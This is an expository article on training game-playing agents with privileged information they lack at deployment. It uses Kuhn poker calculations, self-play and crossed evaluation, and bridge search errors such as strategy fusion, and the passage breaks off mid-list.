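# Training agents with hidden information they will not have when deployed

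## Hidden information, self-play and the meaning of "privileged"

Many games hide information from their players. In poker, players can't see each other's hands, and in the board wargame Stratego, each side arranges its pieces in secret. Programs usually learn such games in a simulator, which is software that deals the cards and applies the rules, and so must keep track of every card. Designers can therefore give the program the hidden cards during training, though it won't have them when it plays real opponents. Researchers call this privileged information, meaning information available to some part of the system during training but not to the deployed agent.

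The practice is common outside games too. *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Springer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a carmaker that fits expensive lidar sensors to a small training fleet to improve a driving program that customers will run on cameras alone. Such extra information can make the finished agent stronger or shorten its training, but it can also teach the agent to act in ways that only work while it has the information. Games add another difficulty because the hidden information belongs to an opponent who is also learning.

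### A poker game with three cards

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2026) defines an imperfect-information game as one in which the players have different information or move at the same time. Texas hold'em is such a game, but Go is not, since both players see the whole board and take turns.

Real poker is too large to work through by hand, so game theorists often use a miniature version that Harold Kuhn solved completely in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950). Kuhn poker has three cards: a jack (J), a queen (Q) and a king (K). Each of two players puts in an ante of 1 and draws one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either checks (declines to bet) or bets 1.

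- After a bet, the second player folds and loses the ante, or calls by matching the bet. After a call the higher card wins 2.
- After a check, the second player may also check, and the higher card wins 1. If the second player bets instead, the first player folds or calls on the same terms.

That makes thirty possible plays, with six deals and five courses of betting for each.

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds Q. The second player holds J or K, and the first player cannot tell which. An information set contains all the true states that a player cannot tell apart at a given decision, so the first player's information set here has two members. The game has twelve information sets, six for each player.

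A policy maps a player's observations to a probability for each available action. An honest player, who sees only what the rules allow, has to use the same probabilities throughout an information set. A privileged policy takes privileged information as an input, so within the same set it can act differently against J than against K.

The honest player must rely on a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden state given what the player has observed. If the player holds Q and nobody has bet, the belief gives J and K equal probability. After the opponent bets, the belief shifts by an amount that depends on how often this opponent bets with each card. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) identifies this dependence as the root of the difficulty, because a move's value is not fixed but depends on what every player's policy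 would have done with other hidden cards.

### The honest equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Kuhn found every equilibrium of the game. The second player has one equilibrium strategy, while the first player has a family of them, which *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on poker agents that exploit weak play, describes with a single parameter α between 0 and 1/3.

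| Card | First player, opening | First player, facing a bet after checking | Second player, after a check | Second player, facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | bet with probability α | fold | bet with probability 1/3 | fold |
| Q | check | call with probability α + 1/3 | check | call with probability 1/3 |
| K | bet with probability 3α | call | bet | call |

So the second player, facing a bet, calls with Q one time in three, and after a check bluffs with J one time in three. (A bluff, in this game, is a bet with J.) Whatever the value of α, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. The sum is easiest to follow at α = 0, where the first player always opens with a check:

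| First player's card | Second player's card | What happens after the check | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | Q | second player checks | −1 |
| J | K | second player bets, first player folds | −1 |
| Q | J | second player bluffs one time in three | +2/3 |
| Q | K | second player bets, first player calls one time in three | −4/3 |
| K | J | second player bluffs one time in three, first player calls | +4/3 |
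| K | Q | second player checks | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3, and dividing by the six equally likely deals gives −1/18. Kuhn attributed the disadvantage to having to act first.

### Why anyone has to bluff

A bet with J can never win a showdown, but it is useful because it changes the opponent's belief. Suppose the first player holds Q, has checked, and now faces a bet. The second player always bets K, and if J bluffs one time in three, bets come from K three times as often as from J. The first player's belief is then one quarter J and three quarters K. The pot is 3 and a call costs 1, so a call wins 3 a quarter of the time and loses 1 the rest of the time. On average, calling exactly breaks even, so the first player can do no better by always calling or always folding.

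Now let the second player stop bluffing and leave everything else unchanged. A bet after a check now means K for certain, and the first player adapts:

- With Q, fold to any bet. This wins 1 against J and loses 1 against K, for an average of 0.
- With K, open with a bet. J folds, which is worth 1, and Q calls one time in three, which is worth 4/3, for an average of 7/6.
- With J, lose the ante, as before.

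Averaged over the three cards, the first player wins 1/18 per hand, so never bluffing with the jack turns the second player's profit of 1/18 into a loss of 1/18. Bluffing with it every time is worse, because the first player then checks every card, calls with Q and K, and wins 1/6 per hand.

How often to bluff depends on the stakes. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives a rule for a bet of 1 into a pot of size k, where the bettor appears to hold the better hand with probability P. The bettor should bluff with probability P/((1 − P)(1 + k)), and the opponent should call with probability k/(1 + k). With k = 2 and P = 1/2, the bettor bluffs one time in three and the opponent calls two times in three. Kuhn's solution agrees, since K always calls and Q calls a third of the time.

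However, not all such games require bluffing. Kuhn also varied the size of the bet. When the bet is twice the ante, the second player can bet K and nothing else, and the game is worth 0.

Game theorists measure weaknesses like the missing bluff by exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy, compared with equilibrium play. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the first player's average winnings when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. Rudolph and colleagues then define

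exploitability = ½ × [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ]

The primed policies are best responses, one for each seat, and the factor of ½ reflects an opponent who plays half the hands in each seat. If both seats play Kuhn's equilibrium, the bracket is −1/18 − (−1/18), so exploitability is zero. If the first player plays the equilibrium and the second never bluffs, exploitability is ½ × (1/18 + 1/18) = 1/18 per hand.

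In large games this calculation takes a lot of computing power, so researchers have mostly compared agents head to head instead. These comparisons can be misleading, because in games with hidden information A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. This is a particular problem when studying privileged information, since an agent trained against the wrong kind of opponent may have a weakness that doesn't show in its win rate against one particular opponent.

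### Learning by self-play

Programs commonly learn these games by self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes as an agent interacting with copies or past versions of itself. Naive self-play can fail badly when information is hidden. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that drifts towards rock soon meets copies that have learned paper, then scissors, and the policies keep cycling.

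For years the usual answer was to build special algorithms based on game theory. Rudolph and colleagues compared those with ordinary reinforcement learning methods in more than 7,000 training runs, and the special algorithms did not perform better. The ordinary methods need careful tuning, most importantly a stronger penalty on policies that become too predictable. Sokota and colleagues made this penalty strong early in training and weaker later to build Ataraxos, a Stratego program. Its training cost a few thousand dollars, and it beat the most decorated human player with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws.

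Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when it led to a better result than expected. The result of one poker hand is a noisy signal, since a sound call can still lose to a king. Many systems therefore train two networks, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how good a position is. Training compares each result with the critic's estimate. Only the actor is used in real play, so the designers may give the critic inputs that the actor lacks. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) uses such a critic, which may "see more of the game" than any actor.

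### Where the hidden information can enter

In a simulated card game, the extra information is easy to obtain. The simulator already stores the opponent's card to settle the showdown, so giving it to a network only means adding one more input. Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, needs a good guess at what the opponent's pieces are. Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. Sokota and colleagues trained a separate belief network to make that guess from the player's own observations, using self-play records for the correct answers.

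Privileged information is harder to get in physical tasks, where someone has to buy and mount sensors such as lidar. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) says the usual assumption of access to the full state is often unrealistic in practice.

Designers can put the hidden information in four main places.

The simplest place to supply the hidden information is the learner's own input. In *Mastering Strategy Card Game (Hearthstone) with Improved Techniques*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let the policy read part of the opponent's deck during training. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) describes a variant, privileged information dropout, which blanks out the extra inputs at random so that the policy does not learn to rely on them.

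The opponent can also receive the hidden information. This may be unintentional, because in self-play the opponent is usually a copy of the learner and receives whatever the learner receives. Xiao and colleagues noticed the problem and limited what the opponent could see.

A third place is the critic, which real play never consults.

Hidden information can also be given to a teacher. An oracle, meaning an agent, planner or teacher that sees the full state, first learns to play well. A student without that access then learns to reproduce the oracle's choices, a process called distillation. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) distinguishes teachers that read the simulator's hidden state from teachers that use expensive sensors the deployed machine will not have.

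Hidden information can also enter training in smaller ways. Hu and colleagues list learned models of the environment, the policies that gather training data, and rewards that the designers compute from hidden quantities.

Training with hidden information can create an input mismatch, where the deployed policy lacks an input it had in training. It can also create an opponent mismatch, where training opponents had information that real opponents lack.

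### How this differs from data leakage

Privileged information resembles data leakage, a well-known mistake in machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and what it predicts, caused by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. One form is an input that the model should not have. Their example is a model for predicting high blood pressure whose inputs included whether the patient took drugs for it. That input would not exist for a new, undiagnosed patient, but it was present in the test data, so the test scores overstated the model's ability. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers, and by May 2024 the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*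 had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers.

With privileged information, the designers know from the start that the input will be missing after deployment, and they build the final predictor or player to work without it. In *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) explain that the extra information may change how the final predictor is learned, but not what it may use after deployment.

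Whether hidden information makes a score misleading depends on whether the agent sees it during evaluation. If a Kuhn poker agent trains with a view of the opponent's card but plays its evaluation games without it, the score is a fair estimate of an honest player's strength. If the card stays visible during evaluation, designers who report the win rate as an honest player's strength are making the blood-pressure mistake.

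## What happens when one player sees the opponent's hand, and when both do

A standard argument in game theory is that extra information cannot make a player worse off, because the player can always ignore it. The conclusion is right for Kuhn poker, but it depends on the game having two players, one winning exactly what the other loses, both playing an equilibrium, and only one getting the information. Self-play with visible cards normally breaks the last condition, since both copies of the agent see them.

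### Why a private look cannot hurt

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's winnings are the other's losses. The first player's value v is the best average result that this player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does:

v = max over π₁ in Π₁ of [ min over π₂ in Π₂ of J(π₁, π₂) ]

Π₁ and Π₂ are the sets of policies open to the two players, and J is again the first player's average winnings. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, prove that v cannot fall when the first player alone learns more. Seeing the opponent's card splits an information set in two, but the player can still follow any old policy by acting the same way in both halves. So Π₁ grows while Π₂ stays the same, and the maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller.

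In Kuhn poker, the first player's equilibrium strategy for the ordinary game, in which neither player sees the other's card, guarantees at least −1/18 per hand on average against any opponent, including one who knows that the first player can see both cards. A first player who can see the second card can always play that strategy.

A player can ignore extra information, but Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022) warn in *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* that this alone does not prove the information is harmless, even in zero-sum games. An opponent who knows about the extra information will play differently, so the new game has a different equilibrium, which might be worse for the player. Extra information still cannot hurt the player in two-player zero-sum games, because the player's equilibrium result equals the best result they can guarantee, and that guarantee cannot fall when the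 player is free to ignore the information. Most other games lack this equality.

"More information" also has a strict meaning here, which is everything the player knew before plus something else. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) instead measures information as a quantity, for example in bits, and allows any small change to what a player observes. It proves that practically every game, including zero-sum games, has some such change that reduces a player's information and raises the player's payoff. This doesn't contradict Lehrer and Rosenberg, because the change can tell the player more about one thing and less about another. A designer who adds the opponent's card to a network's usual inputs is adding information in the strict sense.

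### Where the argument stops working

The condition most easily violated is that only one side gets the information. In a small example from Lehrer and Rosenberg, two players play one of two games, chosen at random with, say, equal probability. In both games, each player chooses left or right, and the first player wins 1 if both choose left. In the second game, the first player also wins 1 if both choose right. Every other outcome has a payoff of 0.

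- If neither player knows which game it is, the value to the first player is 1/3.
- If only the first player knows, the value is 1/2. Choosing left in the first game and right in the second wins half the time, whatever the opponent does.
- If both know, the value is 1/4. In the first game the second player simply chooses right and loses nothing, and in the second game the first player wins half the time.

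So knowing the game is worth 1/6 to the first player as a secret, and costs 1/12 when the opponent knows it too.

*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) extends a theorem by Pęski that compares arrangements of information across all zero-sum games. Arrangement A is at least as good for a player as arrangement B in every zero-sum game exactly when adding noise to that player's information in A, and to the opponent's information in B, can make the two arrangements the same. Roughly, the only changes that are sure to help a player are seeing more and having an opponent who sees less. Showing the hidden cards to both players lets the opponent see more too, so its effect depends on the game.

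Information can also hurt the player who receives it if the game is not zero-sum. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel's 2020 paper describes a game in which two players guess whether a card is red or black. Player 1 guesses aloud, then player 2 guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, the player who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, player 2 names the opposite colour from player 1, and each has an expected payoff of $3. When both know, both name the true colour and each gets $2.

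The payoffs drop in the same way if only player 1 learns the colour and player 2 knows this. Player 2 then copies player 1's guess, expecting it to be right. Player 1 would like to promise to guess blindly, but player 2 has no reason to believe the promise, because player 1 could collect $6 by breaking it if player 2 did.

Bertschinger and colleagues describe the same problem with two competing manufacturers. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose output at the same time, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If one firm instead sees the other's output before choosing, the other firm produces 1/2. The observing firm's best reply is to produce 1/4, which earns it only 1/16. Ignoring what it saw and producing 1/3 would earn it even less, 1/18.

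Information can even hurt everybody. In an example from Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel's 2022 paper, two sides each guess a hidden number between 0 and 1. Each side is penalized for being wrong and for disagreeing with the other, and gets a penalty of 2 if the other side is exactly right. When neither side knows the number, both guess 1/2 and each has an average penalty of 1/6, but when both know it, both guess it exactly and each gets a penalty of 2.

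Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that such cases compare two different games, one in which everyone knows that the player is informed and one in which everyone knows that the player is not. If both situations are instead possibilities within one larger game, a player whose information alone improves cannot be worse off at equilibrium. On this view, the harm comes from the other players knowing that the player is informed. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, identify a class of games in which everyone gains from more information. In these games, a single outcome is best for all players.

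With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player its equilibrium payoff, even if the winnings still add up to zero. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker, the second player can shift winnings between the other two players without leaving equilibrium. The argument still holds for two opposing teams. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel proved in 2022 that more information cannot hurt a team as a whole if its members can coordinate through shared randomness.

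The remaining condition, equilibrium play, assumes that the player makes the best possible use of the information, which a learning program may not do. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani, 2026) tested this in the card game Gin Rummy against a fixed rule-based expert. A search program that read the expert's hidden cards won 85% of games when it simulated 120 continuations per move, and 41% with 10. The same kind of search never won more than 26% when it had to guess the hidden cards. Seeing the cards clearly helped the search program a lot, but the learning agent got no stronger when it was given the opponent's hand as an extra input.

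### Kuhn poker with one card showing

Suppose the first player sees both cards, and the second player knows this but sees only their own. With two of the possible cards, the second player has nothing to decide.

If the second player holds K, the first player has the worse card, checks and folds, and loses 1. If the second player holds J, the first player has the better card and wins 1. The second player can't win by bluffing with J, because the first player sees the J and calls.

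That leaves Q, where the first player holds either K or J and the second player can't tell which. The first player bets K, and can also bluff with J. Let c be the probability that Q calls a bet:

- betting K wins 1 + c on average
- bluffing with J wins 1 − 3c on average
- checking with J loses 1

If c is below 2/3, the first player does better by bluffing with J than by checking, and so will always bluff. If c is above 2/3, the second player loses more than necessary when the first player has K. At c = 2/3, the first player earns 5/3 with K and loses 1 with J, whether bluffing or checking. The first player bluffs with J one time in three so that the second player can't do better by always folding or always calling.

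Adding up the six deals gives −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 5/3 − 1 = 2/3, and dividing by six gives 1/9. The first player has gone from losing 1/18 per hand to winning 1/9.

If only the second player sees both cards, the first player always loses 1 with J and always wins 1 with K. With Q, the first player checks and calls bets two-thirds of the time, losing a total of 2/3 over the two deals in which they hold Q. The value to the first player is −1/9.

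### Kuhn poker with both cards showing

When both players see both hands, neither bluffs, because a bluff works only if a better hand folds, and a player who can see that they have the better hand never folds. The player with the better card wins the ante of 1. Each player has the better card in three of the six deals, so the value of the game is 0.

| | Second player honest | Second player sees both cards |
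|---|---|---|
| First player honest | −1/18 | −1/9 |
| First player sees both cards | +1/9 | 0 |

As the theorem requires, moving down a column never hurts the first player, and moving right along a row never helps them. Giving both players the view, which means moving from the top left to the bottom right, happens to help the first player by 1/18.

In a slightly different game it does the opposite. In *On the Role of Chance Moves and Information in Two-Person Games*, Dreef and Borm (2003) imagine a poker player who pays someone to hold up a mirror behind the opponent, and ask what the mirror is worth if the opponent may have one too. Their "minipoker" uses three cards and the same stakes, but if the first player checks, the hand goes straight to a showdown, so only the first player can bet.

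| | Second player honest | Second player sees both cards |
|---|---|---|
| First player honest | +1/18 | 0 |
| First player sees both cards | +1/9 | 0 |

In minipoker, opening both hands lowers the first player's expected payoff by 1/18, because only the first player can bluff and open hands make bluffing impossible. The table also shows that the first player gains 1/18 from a mirror that reveals the opponent's hand if the opponent has no mirror, and nothing if the opponent has one too.

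### A player who learned among opponents who could see

The +1/9 in Kuhn poker applies when the second player has adapted to an opponent who sees both cards. An equilibrium player who doesn't know their card is visible will still bluff with J one time in three and call with Q only one time in three. The first player can exploit both habits and win 1/3 per hand.

In this case, the first player was trained by self-play with both cards visible, still sees both, and plays against the same honest equilibrium player. This isolates the opponent mismatch, because the learner still has every input it trained with. The next table compares the learner's play with the best possible play, assuming that the learner calls bets when it has the better card and folds when it has the worse one.

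| First player's card | Second player's card | Best play with the view | Result | Play learned when both see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | Q | bluff | 0 | check | −1 |
| J | K | check, then fold | −1 | check, then fold | −1 |
| Q | J | check, then call a bluff | +4/3 | bet or check | +1 or +4/3 |
| Q | K | check, then fold | −1 | check, then fold | −1 |
| K | J | check, then call a bluff | +4/3 | bet or check | +1 or +4/3 |
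| K | Q | bet | +4/3 | bet or check | +4/3 or +1 |

Best play gets a total of 2 over the six deals, or 1/3 per hand. The trained player gets a total of between 0 and 1, or between 0 and 1/6 per hand.

The range comes from ties in training, where a player with the better card won exactly 1 whether it bet and the opponent folded or it checked and the opponent checked too. Against an honest opponent the two choices have different results, because J sometimes bluffs after a check and Q sometimes calls a bet. A learner that happens to bet against J and check against Q earns 0, one that does the reverse earns 1/6, and one that splits every tie evenly earns 1/12. The usual self-play penalty on predictable policies pushes towards an even split.

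Even with the luckiest habits, the learner gains only half of the available 1/3, and the whole shortfall is in the first row. With J against Q the learner should bluff, because an honest opponent folds a Q two times in three. In training, the opponent could see the J and called every bluff, so the learner correctly stopped bluffing. It can now see that the opponent has a Q, but it has never seen an opponent fold a Q to a bluff.

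The learner also faces some unfamiliar positions. When both players see both cards, nobody bets with the worse card, so the learner rarely or never had to answer a bet while holding the better one. Random exploration early in training may have taught it to call. If not, its response there is arbitrary. A learner that checks with every card and folds to every bet would lose 2/9 per hand to the honest player, although it sees both cards, while an honest equilibrium player in the same seat would lose only 1/18.

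The learner does even worse when it plays second, again seeing both cards, against a first player who uses the honest equilibrium that always opens with a check (α = 0). The learner has never found bluffing profitable, and it is indifferent between betting and checking with the better card. It earns between 0 and 1/18 per hand, although it could earn 2/9. An honest player, who sees only one card, earns 1/18 in that seat, so seeing the opponent's card has not helped the learner.

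In Hearthstone, Xiao and colleagues describe such training as "inconsistent" with games against opponents who cannot peek.

The mismatch also arises when the hidden information is moves rather than cards. *On Information Asymmetry in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tampubolon, Ceribasic and Boche, 2020) studies two agents that learn by estimating the long-run reward of each action, where only one can observe the other's moves. The agent that can't observe them learns the best policy against its opponent's behavior during training, including the opponent's experimental moves. The opponent plays differently once training ends, so that policy is no longer quite the best reply. The loss is small in this setting, and the two agents still end up close to an equilibrium. The loss is bigger in Kuhn poker, because an opponent who sees the other player's hand changes which hands are worth bluffing.

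Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) met a related problem in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*. To save time, they started some training games in the middle, from positions that skilled players had reached. The players still saw only what the rules allow, but the hidden information followed a different distribution, so the agents could learn the equilibrium of the altered game. To fix this, they mixed altered games with ordinary ones and gave the agent an extra input that identifies which kind it is playing. They set this input to "ordinary" for evaluation. Designers could do the same with visible hands by marking the games in which the opponent can see the learner's hand. The learner would then need enough games against opponents who cannot see its hand to learn how to bluff them.

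### Why a self-play score cannot reveal the problem

Kelidari and colleagues write that an agent "only ties copies of itself". In a zero-sum game, two copies that swap seats regularly must each average 0, because whatever one wins the other loses. If the game always has a winner, each copy wins 50% of the time.

Two agents who see each other's hands and never bluff will score 50% against each other, but so will two equilibrium players who can't see, or two players who fold every hand. Measuring a new version against older ones is a little better than self-play, since it can show whether the agent is improving. But if the older versions could also see, the agent may only be getting better at playing against opponents who see.

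### The crossed test

To find an opponent mismatch, designers have to vary who sees the opponent's hand during training separately from who sees it during evaluation. There are four possibilities for each, which makes sixteen combinations.

The table below shows the learner's average winnings per hand in Kuhn poker when it plays in the first seat. Each row is a learner that has reached an equilibrium of its own training game. Each column is an evaluation in which the opponent plays its best response to the learner, given what the opponent can see.

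| Who saw in training | Evaluation: neither sees | Evaluation: only the learner sees | Evaluation: only the opponent sees | Evaluation: both see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1/18 | −1/18 | −2/9 | −2/9 |
| Only the learner | input missing | +1/9 | input missing | −1/18 |
| Only the opponent | −1/9 | −1/9 | −1/9 | −1/9 |
| Both | input missing | 0 | input missing | 0 |

A learner trained without seeing the opponent's card has no input for it, so its result is the same whether or not the card is visible during evaluation. "Input missing" marks the cases where a learner trained with the card is evaluated without it. Its result then depends on what the designers substitute for the card.

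Where the training and evaluation conditions match, the table gives the values of the four games. A designer who tests agents only under their training conditions will see only these values, which don't show the effect of a mismatch. Comparing entries down a column does show it. When only the learner sees in evaluation, the learner that trained against honest opponents wins 1/9 per hand, and the one that trained against seeing opponents wins 0.

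Training against opponents that see its hand can hurt an honest learner too. In the first column, the learner trained this way loses 1/9 per hand, twice as much as the one trained against honest opponents. It has learned never to bet with J, because a seeing opponent always calls, and to call with Q two times in three, because a seeing opponent bluffs only when it helps. An honest opponent can exploit both habits by folding Q to every bet and betting K whenever possible.

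In larger games, designers need a substitute for the exact best response. Kelidari and colleagues use their rule-based Gin Rummy expert, which never takes part in training and scores about 50% against itself. The expert beat every agent they trained in at least 70% of games, including agents that beat random play more than 99% of the time. They also use the expert to choose which saved version of an agent to keep, which they note makes their headline figures somewhat optimistic.

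Testing against a fixed opponent, even a strong one, can also fail to reveal a weakness. The honest learner that trained against seeing opponents loses 1/9 per hand to a best response, but only 1/18 to Kuhn's equilibrium second player, the same as a perfect first player would lose. Its mistakes don't show against the equilibrium player because bluffing with J or calling with Q makes no difference on average against that opponent. Finding the weakness takes an opponent that adapts to the learner. Designers can approximate one by freezing the learner and training a new opponent against it, with only the information that the rules allow.

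## What a policy loses when its extra information is taken away

The cells marked "input missing" in the crossed test are cases of input mismatch, where a policy trained with the opponent's card as an input must play without it. The policy still has to produce a move, so the designers must fill that input with something else.

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker trained by self-play with both cards visible. It learned to fold J to any bet, call any bet with K, and, with Q, call against J and fold against K. After a check, it never bets J. If the first player's card is then removed from its input, the right response to a bet is still clear with J or K, but with Q it depended entirely on the missing card.

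### What can fill the gap

The easiest substitute for the missing card is a blank. A network often receives a card as three numbers, with a 1 for the card that is present and 0 for the other two, so a blank is three zeros. That input never occurred in training, so the network never learned how to respond to it. The blank may also disturb decisions that never depended on the missing card, such as calling with K, because the same network computes them all. Randomly removing the card during training avoids this problem because the training data then includes blanks.

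Another option is to run the policy once for each card the opponent might hold and average the results. Write b(h) for the belief that the hidden state is h, and π(a | o, h) for the probability that the privileged policy chooses action a when it observes o and sees h. The averaged policy is then

π̄(a | o) = Σ over h of b(h) × π(a | o, h)

If a player holds Q, faces a bet, and considers J and K equally likely for the opponent, averaging the actions of a policy that sees the opponent's card gives a policy that calls half the time. A student that imitates a see-everything teacher learns the same average.

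The designers can also draw a single hidden card from the belief and let the policy play as if that guess were correct. On any one decision, this produces each move exactly as often as averaging does, because the player guesses J with probability b(J) and calls when it does. The two methods differ only in games with several decisions, where a player that keeps its guess follows a plan suited to one hidden state, while a player that guesses again each time may change plans halfway.

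Both methods have a weakness that a better belief can't fix. They mix only moves that are right for some particular hidden state, so they never make a move that is right only for a player who doesn't know the state. With J after a check, for example, the see-everything policy checks against both Q and K, so no weighting of those choices produces a bluff.

### The averaging player in Kuhn poker

Take the second player who averages moves and assumes that bets come equally often from J and K. It calls with Q half the time and never bluffs with J. A first player who knows this does best as follows:

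- With J, check and lose 1. Betting would be worse, because it loses 1/2 on average against Q and 2 against K, for an average of −5/4.
- With Q, check. This wins 1 against J, which never bluffs, and loses 1 to K, for an average of 0.
- With K, bet. This wins 1 against J and 3/2 on average against Q, for an average of 5/4.

The average over the three cards is (−1 + 0 + 5/4)/3 = 1/12. The first player should lose 1/18 per hand, so the averaging player has given away 5/36 per hand. The missing bluff accounts for 1/9, and calling with Q half the time instead of a third of the time accounts for the remaining 1/36.

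A more realistic belief doesn't help. Under the equilibrium belief, J has a probability of one quarter after a bet, so the averaging player would call a quarter of the time. That is too rare, so the first player profits by always betting J. The first player then loses only 7/8 on average with J and wins 9/8 with K, and again gains 1/12 per hand overall.

The player could also average payoffs instead of moves and pick the move with the best average. If the player holds Q and considers the opponent's two possible cards equally likely, calling wins 2 or loses 2, which averages 0, while folding loses 1. So this player always calls with Q, and a first player who bets every K wins an average of 1/6 per hand.

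| How the second player handles the missing card | Q facing a bet | J after a check | First player's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank that happens to produce a fold | always folds | never bluffs | +1/6 |
| Blank that happens to produce a call | always calls | never bluffs | +1/6 |
| Average of moves, J and K equally likely | calls half the time | never bluffs | +1/12 |
| Average of moves, J one quarter likely | calls a quarter of the time | never bluffs | +1/12 |
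| Best average payoff, J and K equally likely | always calls | never bluffs | +1/6 |
| Honest equilibrium | calls a third of the time | bluffs a third of the time | −1/18 |

Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*, measured the same loss for the payoff-averaging player, 0.166 per hand in the second seat. Against an equilibrium first player it still won the full 0.056, or 1/18. As with the mismatched learners in the crossed test, its mistakes don't reduce its winnings until an opponent adapts to them.

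### Strategy fusion

Programs for larger games average payoffs over many imagined deals, a method called perfect-information Monte Carlo search. Ginsberg (2001) used it to build GIB, a bridge program. For each decision, GIB deals the unseen cards at random, usually 50 times, in ways that fit the bidding and the play so far. It works out the result of every possible move in each deal as if all four hands were face up, then plays the move with the best total.

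GIB was much stronger than earlier bridge programs. It solved 100 of 180 problems in a commercial training program, while a rival program solved 33. In a 1998 contest against 34 of the world's best card players, it finished twelfth.

Ginsberg also explains a mistake that no number of imagined deals can correct. Suppose a player needs to know which opponent holds the queen of spades, and has four lines of play:

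- Line A works if West has the queen.
- Line B works if East has it.
- Line C puts off the guess until later.
- Line D works wherever the queen is.

The calculation correctly gives A and B a 50% chance each and D a 100% chance. But it also gives C a 100% chance, because in every imagined deal the cards are face up when the guess comes. GIB therefore picks at random between C and D. Since C actually works half the time, GIB succeeds 75% of the time in a position where D always succeeds.

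This error, called strategy fusion, is averaging perfect-information solutions as if the player could choose differently in states it cannot tell apart. Long and colleagues credit the idea to Ian Frank and David Basin, who developed it in work on bridge that began with *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Frank and Basin, 1996). *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) defines it formally. A policy creates strategy fusion at an information set if it assigns different action probabilities to two histories in that set, and the amount of fusion is the number of such sets.

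The error can also come from assuming that the opponent sees hidden information. In an example from Arjonilla and colleagues, the first player either leaves and loses 0.6 or secretly chooses rock, paper or scissors. The second player then chooses without seeing that choice. Playing is worth 0 on average, since the second player can do no better than choose at random. A search with everything visible gives the second player the winning reply every time, so the first player appears to lose 1 by playing, and the search selects leaving.

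Fusion doesn't always lead to a bad move. In Kuhn poker, a first player who checks with Q appears to break even when the check is evaluated with the cards face up, because the player can call a bet from J and fold to a bet from K. Against an equilibrium opponent whose card is hidden, the check loses 1/3 on average. But betting Q loses more, so overestimating the check does no harm. Long and colleagues note that fusion causes an error only when a position has both a move that fusion overvalues, such as Ginsberg's line C, and a move that is actually better, such as line D.

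### Non-locality

The other error Frank and Basin identify is non-locality. In chess, the value of a position depends only on what can happen from there on. With hidden information, it can also depend on branches the players passed up, because an opponent with private knowledge steers the game towards favourable positions.

Long and colleagues give an example with two equally likely hidden states. The opponent knows the state and can win at once in one of them. If the game continues, the player should infer that the other state is the true one and choose accordingly. But a search that starts from the current position still treats both states as possible, so it chooses at random.

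The same thing happens with Q facing a bet in Kuhn poker. Calling ends the hand, so a search from that point covers only two showdowns. But whether to call depends on how often the first player bets with J, which in turn depends on what J could have earned by checking, and the search leaves out that branch because it starts after the bet.

Later algorithms reduce these errors but need more computation. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) compared Monte Carlo sampling with a new method, payoff-reduction minimaxing, on a large set of bridge problems. Sampling solved 66% of them and the new method solved more than 95%. The new method also exposed five errors in the expert text that supplied the answers. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (2019) describes a search that removes strategy fusion given enough time, though it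 still assumes that the opponents see all the cards.

Arjonilla and colleagues use a program that plans its first few moves under hidden information and only then switches to estimates that assume perfect information. They prove that planning further ahead under hidden information never increases the number of fused information sets, and that in a finite game, planning far enough ahead removes them all. However, each extra step needs many more samples.

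### Where averaging still plays well

Bridge programs did well with a method that has two known errors, and Long and colleagues tried to find out why. They generated small artificial games, with 10,000 for each setting, and played perfect-information Monte Carlo search against an equilibrium player. They varied three properties:

- **Leaf correlation** is the probability that a player's last choices all lead to the same result. When it is low, the outcome stays open until the final move. Averaging did worst here, probably because every imagined deal can still be won later, which makes the early moves look equally good.
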